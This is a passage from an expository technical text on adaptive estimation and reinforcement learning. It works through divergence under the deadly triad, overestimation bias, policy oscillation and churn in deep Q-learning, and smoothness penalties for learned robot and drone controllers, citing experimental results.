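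The test signal mustn't fade just because predictions have become accurate. Oveissi and Goel (2026), in *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence*, point out that the prediction error tends to zero whether or not the estimates are right, as in Åström's loop. They instead tie the signal's amplitude to p, the estimator's uncertainty in its least certain direction:

amplitude = σ₀ (p/p₀)^β,

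where σ₀ and p₀ are the starting values and β is between 0 and 1. They prove that the amplitude and the uncertainty both tend to zero and that the estimates converge to the truth.

Oveissi and Goel simulated a system with six unknown parameters and an input made of two sine waves. Identifying six parameters takes three frequencies, so the estimates never converged without a test signal, but they did with either a constant test signal or the fading one. A larger β disturbs the system less but slows learning. Since 1/p grows roughly in proportion to the squared amplitude, β = 0.5 makes the variance of the test signal fall as 1/√t after t steps, the same rate as in the linear-quadratic calculation. Their proof covers only stable systems without noise, so it doesn't show that the method would work on a system that needs control to remain stable.

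Other recent work accepts that some directions will never receive enough excitation. *Partial Excitation in Parameter Learning* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two signals that are always equal and opposite, sin t and −sin t. The data determine only the difference between the two parameters, so 5 and 2 fit exactly as well as 103 and 100. The paper's algorithm identifies the directions the data cover and learns only in those, where the error shrinks exponentially if there is no noise. Several estimators can also share their results to recover all the parameters without test signals, but only if their sensors together happen to cover every direction.

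Partial excitation also makes it harder to decide which old data to forget. An estimator has to forget to follow a changing system, but if it forgets during a quiet period, it loses information it can't replace. One existing scheme slows its forgetting when the least excited direction becomes weak. *On sparsity and directional forgetting in adaptive control* (2026) gives an example in which one direction receives no new data after the first time unit, while another receives a steady supply. The scheme stops forgetting to protect the first direction, and the stored information about the second grows without limit. This is a reason to forget at a separate rate in each direction.

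## Value learning that always acts on its best current estimate

Q-learning and similar methods correct each estimate towards a target that contains another of the agent's own estimates, whereas the adaptive controllers in the last section corrected theirs against measured outputs. Most of these agents then take the *greedy* action, the one with the highest estimate. This can fail in three ways: the estimates can grow without limit, the policy can switch back and forth forever, and a robot's commands can jump between the extremes of their range.

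### Values that grow without any reward

Suppose state A always leads to state B, and every reward is zero. The agent calculates both values from a single adjustable number w. It values A at w and B at 2w, so the correct w is 0. If it updates only A, the target is γ × 2w, and a step of size α changes w to

w + α(2γw − w) = w × [1 + α(2γ − 1)].

With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, each update multiplies w by 1.098, so w grows about 11,500-fold in 100 updates. Moving A's value towards the target moves B's value twice as far, so the target moves away faster than the estimate approaches it. w grows whenever γ is above 0.5, and a smaller α only slows the growth.

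Three ingredients combine to cause this, and Sutton and Barto call them the *deadly triad*. One is approximation, because A and B share the number w. Another is *bootstrapping*, which means learning from one's own estimates. The last is off-policy data, because the agent updates A without also updating B as often as it would visit B. Removing any one of them stops the growth here:

- If each state has its own entry in a table, B's estimate stays where it is and A's settles at 0.99 times that value.
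- If the target is the actual return, which is zero, each update multiplies w by 0.9.
- If B leads back to itself and the agent learns from the states it really visits, almost every update is at B. Each of these multiplies w by 1 − 4α(1 − γ), or 0.996, so 24 of them more than undo one update at A.

*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives a version in which B leads back to itself but 99 per cent of the data still come from A. In this version, the estimates move away from zero.

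Leemon Baird published a six-state example of the same problem in 1995. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* contrasts it with TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that used approximation and bootstrapping but avoided divergence because it learned from its own play. *Learning to Play*, a 2026 textbook, cites an example in which on-policy training also diverges, so the survey's conclusion that any two of the ingredients are safe together is too strong as a general rule.

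### Keeping the estimates finite

The usual remedy is a *target network*, a second copy of the value network that supplies the targets and changes only occasionally. In the two-state example, this slows the growth but doesn't stop it. If the copy holds w at 1 for 100 updates, the estimate approaches 1.98, and the copy then takes that value. The estimate roughly doubles every 100 updates instead of growing 11,500-fold.

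Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, made several divergent algorithms converge by adding a *ridge penalty*, which pulls the parameters towards zero. With a penalty of ηw² in the example, the estimate approaches 1.98/(1 + η) instead of 1.98, so it shrinks only if η is above 0.98. A penalty that large has almost as much weight as the squared error and would badly distort the estimates in a task with real rewards.

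*Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) notes that Q-learning can still be unstable even when it estimates values as a weighted sum of features. It describes a variant that is provably stable because it combines a target network with truncation, which caps the estimates.

Other remedies change the update. Baird's solution accounts for the fact that changing w also moves the target. Each update then multiplies w by 1 − α(2γ − 1)², or 0.904. In other problems, however, this method can converge to a different answer. Normalising the features so that A and B have inputs of the same size would give both states the value w, and each update would multiply w by 0.999. But with only one feature, the agent could no longer tell the two states apart. Waiting n steps before using an estimate replaces γ with γ^n, which stops the growth once n reaches 69.

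*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018) tested several of these ideas on deep Q-learning and found that it diverged less readily than its reputation suggested. A separate target network greatly reduced the remaining instability, and waiting more steps before bootstrapping led to fewer unrealistically high value estimates, but neither removed the problem. Instability increased when the agent strongly favoured certain transitions in its updates, which makes the data more off-policy.

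### The bias in taking a maximum

Q-learning's targets use the highest estimated action value in the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose every action is worth 0, and the error in each estimate is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages 0.56 with two actions, 1.54 with ten, and 2.5 with 100.

The planner that picked the best-looking of twenty gambles made the same error once, but a Q-learning agent can repeat it at every step because the inflated estimate becomes part of the target for the previous state. If an error of 1.54 recurs in every state and γ is 0.99, the estimates settle near 0.99 × 1.54/0.01, or about 152, although every action's true value is zero.

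*Double Q-learning* keeps two sets of estimates, one to choose the next action and the other to value it. If the two sets' errors are independent, the chosen action's value in the second set averages 0 in this example, and the bias disappears. When the actions differ in value, the method tends to underestimate instead, because it sometimes chooses an inferior action. Overestimation and divergence also reinforce each other. In the 2018 tests, larger networks were less stable than smaller ones, except with double Q-learning.

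### Policies that keep switching

Learning on-policy stops the growth in the two-state example, but it introduces another feedback loop. The estimates determine the greedy action, the greedy action determines the data, and the data change the estimates. When two actions have nearly equal estimates, a tiny change can switch the greedy action, and the resulting data can switch it back.

*API Survey*, a review by Dimitri Bertsekas, gives an example with the same values, w for A and 2w for B. In terms of rewards, an agent in state A can stay, which nearly always succeeds and gives a reward of 1, or move to B, which gives no reward and leads back to A. It should always stay. With γ = 0.9, an agent that stays learns that A is worth about 10. This sets B's value to about 20, so moving looks better. Once the agent always moves, it receives no reward and w falls towards 0, so staying looks better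 again.

If the agent learns in small steps, it switches actions as soon as w crosses 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11, where the two actions have equal estimates. After that, w stays close to 1.11 while the policy keeps switching, which Bertsekas calls *chattering*. A designer who monitored only w would think training had finished, but the agent would be earning slightly less than half of what it could.

*Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) shows that a policy can oscillate even when the agent correctly values every state it visits and never bootstraps. In the paper's example, the agent can go left through states L1 and L2, with rewards of −1 and then 1, or right through R1 and R2, with rewards of −1 and then 3. The right path is worth 2 and the left path 0. The agent has to give L1 and R2 the same value, and likewise L2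 and R1.

After going left, the agent correctly values L1 at 0 and L2 at 1. This also gives R1 a value of 1, so right looks better. After going right, the agent correctly values R1 at 2 and R2 at 3. This gives L1 a value of 3, so left looks better. The agent alternates forever and averages 1 per run.

Reordering the left path's rewards to 1 and then −1 makes the result worse. When the agent goes left, it now estimates R1's value as −1, below L1's correct value of 0. When it goes right, it still estimates L1's value as 3, above R1's 2. It prefers the left path in both cases, so it converges to the worst policy. Its estimates are accurate for the states on its own path, but its choice also depends on its estimates for states it isn't visiting.

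### Making the policy settle

A *softer* policy, whose action probabilities change gradually with the estimates, can stop the switching. In Young and Sutton's first example, a sufficiently soft policy settles on taking each path half the time, but its average return of 1 is no better than alternating. In their second example, the soft policy still goes left more often than right. *A reinterpretation of the policy oscillation phenomenon in approximate policy iteration* treats greedy methods as an extreme case of *policy gradient* methods, which adjust the action probabilities directly, and derives an algorithm that can operate anywhere between the two.

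Bertsekas (2010), in *Pathologies of Temporal Difference Methods in Approximate Dynamic Programming*, explains why making the policy settle is worthwhile. If the value estimates for every policy are within δ of the true values, a policy that keeps changing can fall short of the best one by up to 2γδ/(1 − γ)², while a policy that settles can fall short by up to 2γδ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, these limits are 19,800δ and 198δ.

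*Aggregation* groups states and averages their values using fixed weights. This guarantees that the policy settles, but the final policy may be bad. With equal weights in Young and Sutton's first example, L1 gets a value of 1.33 and R1 gets 0.67, so the agent always goes left.

Bertsekas reports that in the video game Tetris, policy iteration with 22 features of the board averaged a few thousand points, while a random search over weights for the same features averaged 600,000 to 900,000. He attributes the low scores to oscillation between poor policies. Oscillation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a policy gradient method and a method based on linear programming also averaged only a few thousand points. Bertsekas suspects that related problems affected these two methods.

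### How often deep networks change their preferred action

Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often the greedy action changes in deep Q-learning agents that play Atari games. A single update changed it in about 9 per cent of states for DoubleDQN and about 6 per cent for R2D2. At the higher rate, an agent that makes ten million updates would change its greedy action in each state almost a million times on average. The researchers also asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it takes to change the greedy action in 10 per cent of states. The median answer was 1,000, but it takes only about one.

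Much of this *policy churn* does nothing to improve the policy. The preferred action still changed in about 5 per cent of states at each update after scores had levelled off. The feedback loop through the data does not explain the churn, which remained high when the researchers held the data fixed and when they replaced bootstrapped targets with actual returns. It fell sharply only when they replaced the deep network with a linear function. Churn probably occurs because an update based on a few dozen transitions changes a deep network's estimates in many other states, some of which have two actions with almost equal values. A training method that widened the gaps between action values also reduced churn.

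Churn can also help the agent explore. DoubleDQN normally takes a random action 1 per cent of the time, but in many games it learned just as well without random actions. Removing most of the churn as well, by letting a rarely updated copy of the network choose the actions, made performance collapse in most games. Refreshing the copy about every 1,000 updates kept most of the benefit, so the agents needed far less churn than they had.

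*Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how churn in the values and churn in the policy increase each other and bias later updates, and it proposes reducing both. Schaul and colleagues' results suggest that an agent with less churn may need another source of exploration.

### Why learned controllers choose extreme commands

A robot's actions are commands to its motors. Rapid changes in these commands can damage the hardware and, according to *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026), can greatly shorten the life of components.

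Part of the cause is the objective. *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?* (Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues, 2021) points out that switching between extremes (*bang-bang control*) is often optimal when the objective doesn't penalize commands. Suppose a command a, between −1 and 1, adds sa to future reward, where s depends on the state. The best command is 1 whenever s is positive and −1 whenever it is negative, so a change in s from 0.1 to −0.1 reverses the motor at full power. With a penalty of a², the best command is s/2, and the same change in s moves the command only from 0.05 to −0.05.

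In one study, policies that could use only the two extreme commands did about as well as ordinary ones on most of the standard simulated tasks tested. Many ordinary policies also ended up using mostly the extremes. The restricted policies handled noisy and delayed sensors just as well as the ordinary ones, possibly because the simulated bodies' inertia smoothed out the jumps. An agent has little reason to be gentle on these benchmarks, because most of them don't penalize effort, heat or wear.

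Some agents choose extreme commands even when a gentle one would be best. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, using a task with no noise or inertia, in which the ideal command equals the current error. Their agents learned something close to on-off control. For example, if the error is 0.3 and every command moves the system by 1, the error alternates between 0.3 and −0.7 forever.

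Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods*, trace the problem to the critic's estimates. Suppose the estimate for command a in state s is

msa − ½μa²,

where m is how strongly the state affects the slope of the estimate and μ is how sharply the estimate curves. The best command is then (m/μ)s. With m = 1 and μ = 0.01, the estimate is almost flat, and a sensor error of 0.01 moves the command by 1, or half its range.

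In their tests, ordinary critics had the downward curve that the theory requires in only 14 to 47 per cent of visited states. Training the critic to keep this curve and to react less to small changes in the state raised the figure to between 64 and 100 per cent. This training made the commands about as smooth as direct penalties on the policy do, and returns were competitive. The theory applies only when the best command lies inside the permitted range. Lee and colleagues say that policies rarely reach the limits in practice, but this conflicts with Seyde and colleagues' observations.

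### What steadiness costs on a drone

Mysore and colleagues developed a smoothness penalty called CAPS and tested it on a four-rotor drone. The penalty discourages differences between consecutive commands and between commands in similar states. They compared it with Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller whose reward already encouraged smoothness. Neuroflight's rapid commands could overheat the motors or make the drone impossible to fly. The table gives results from real flights, including flights with a conventional controller.

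| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Average current (amps) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 5.01 | 8.07 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 |
| Penalty on consecutive commands | 7.82 | 7.59 |
| Penalty on similar states | 14.85 | 4.59 |
| CAPS (both penalties) | 9.28 | 4.86 |

CAPS used 79 per cent less current than Neuroflight, but its tracking error was 79 per cent larger, which Mysore and colleagues considered acceptable for flight. The penalty may not explain the whole difference, because they also simplified the reward and compared the average of ten CAPS controllers with the single best Neuroflight one. The conventional controller tracked more accurately than any of the learned ones and used about a third of Neuroflight's current.

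Filtering the commands instead of adding a penalty changes how the system responds, much as the X-15's notch filter did. When the researchers added filters to a controller that had trained without them, some caused overshoot and one caused a complete loss of control. Algorithms that keep some randomness in their actions, such as PPO and SAC, tended to learn somewhat smoother control even without a penalty.

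### Adding the penalty gradually

A penalty can also prevent the agent from learning the task. When Seyde and colleagues penalized commands in tasks with rare rewards, ordinary policies learned to do almost nothing and received no reward. The on-off policies couldn't reduce the penalty by using weaker commands, so they kept exploring and solved the tasks.

In *Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ahn, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoid this by increasing the penalty steadily from zero during training. Their method, CATS, penalises only differences between consecutive commands. They tested it with two algorithms on five simulated tasks. CATS reduced a measure of rapid changes in the commands by 63 per cent on average, and mean return was higher than without a penalty in all ten cases, although some differences were tiny. For a four-legged robot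 trained with SAC, the return was 3,656 without a penalty, 2,572 with the full penalty from the start and 4,251 with the gradual increase.

CATS also makes the policy less sensitive to sensor noise. If two states can lead to the same next state, the penalty pulls both their commands towards the command in that next state, and so towards each other. Ahn and colleagues prove that the average squared difference between two such commands is at most twice the average penalty.

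Limiting a network's sensitivity to every change in its input can hurt performance more. On a two-legged walking task with PPO, LipsNet++, which does this, reduced the return from 3,510 to 2,344, while CATS raised it to 4,071. Ahn and colleagues tuned LipsNet++ as much as CATS but used existing settings for the other methods, so comparisons with those methods are less reliable.

They also trained controllers in simulation and ran them on a real robot arm, which had to hold its hand near each of 36 targets for one second. Plain PPO stayed within 10 centimetres of the target every time in simulation but only 8 per cent of the time on the real arm, where it oscillated. On the real arm, CAPS succeeded 50 per cent of the time and CATS 72 per cent. When the hand had to stay within 5 centimetres, the success rates were 3 per cent for PPO, zero for CAPS and 17 per cent for CATS. The oscillation mattered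 less when the arm only had to put down a cube. In ten attempts each, PPO succeeded four times, CATS five and CAPS six, but ten attempts are too few to rank the methods.
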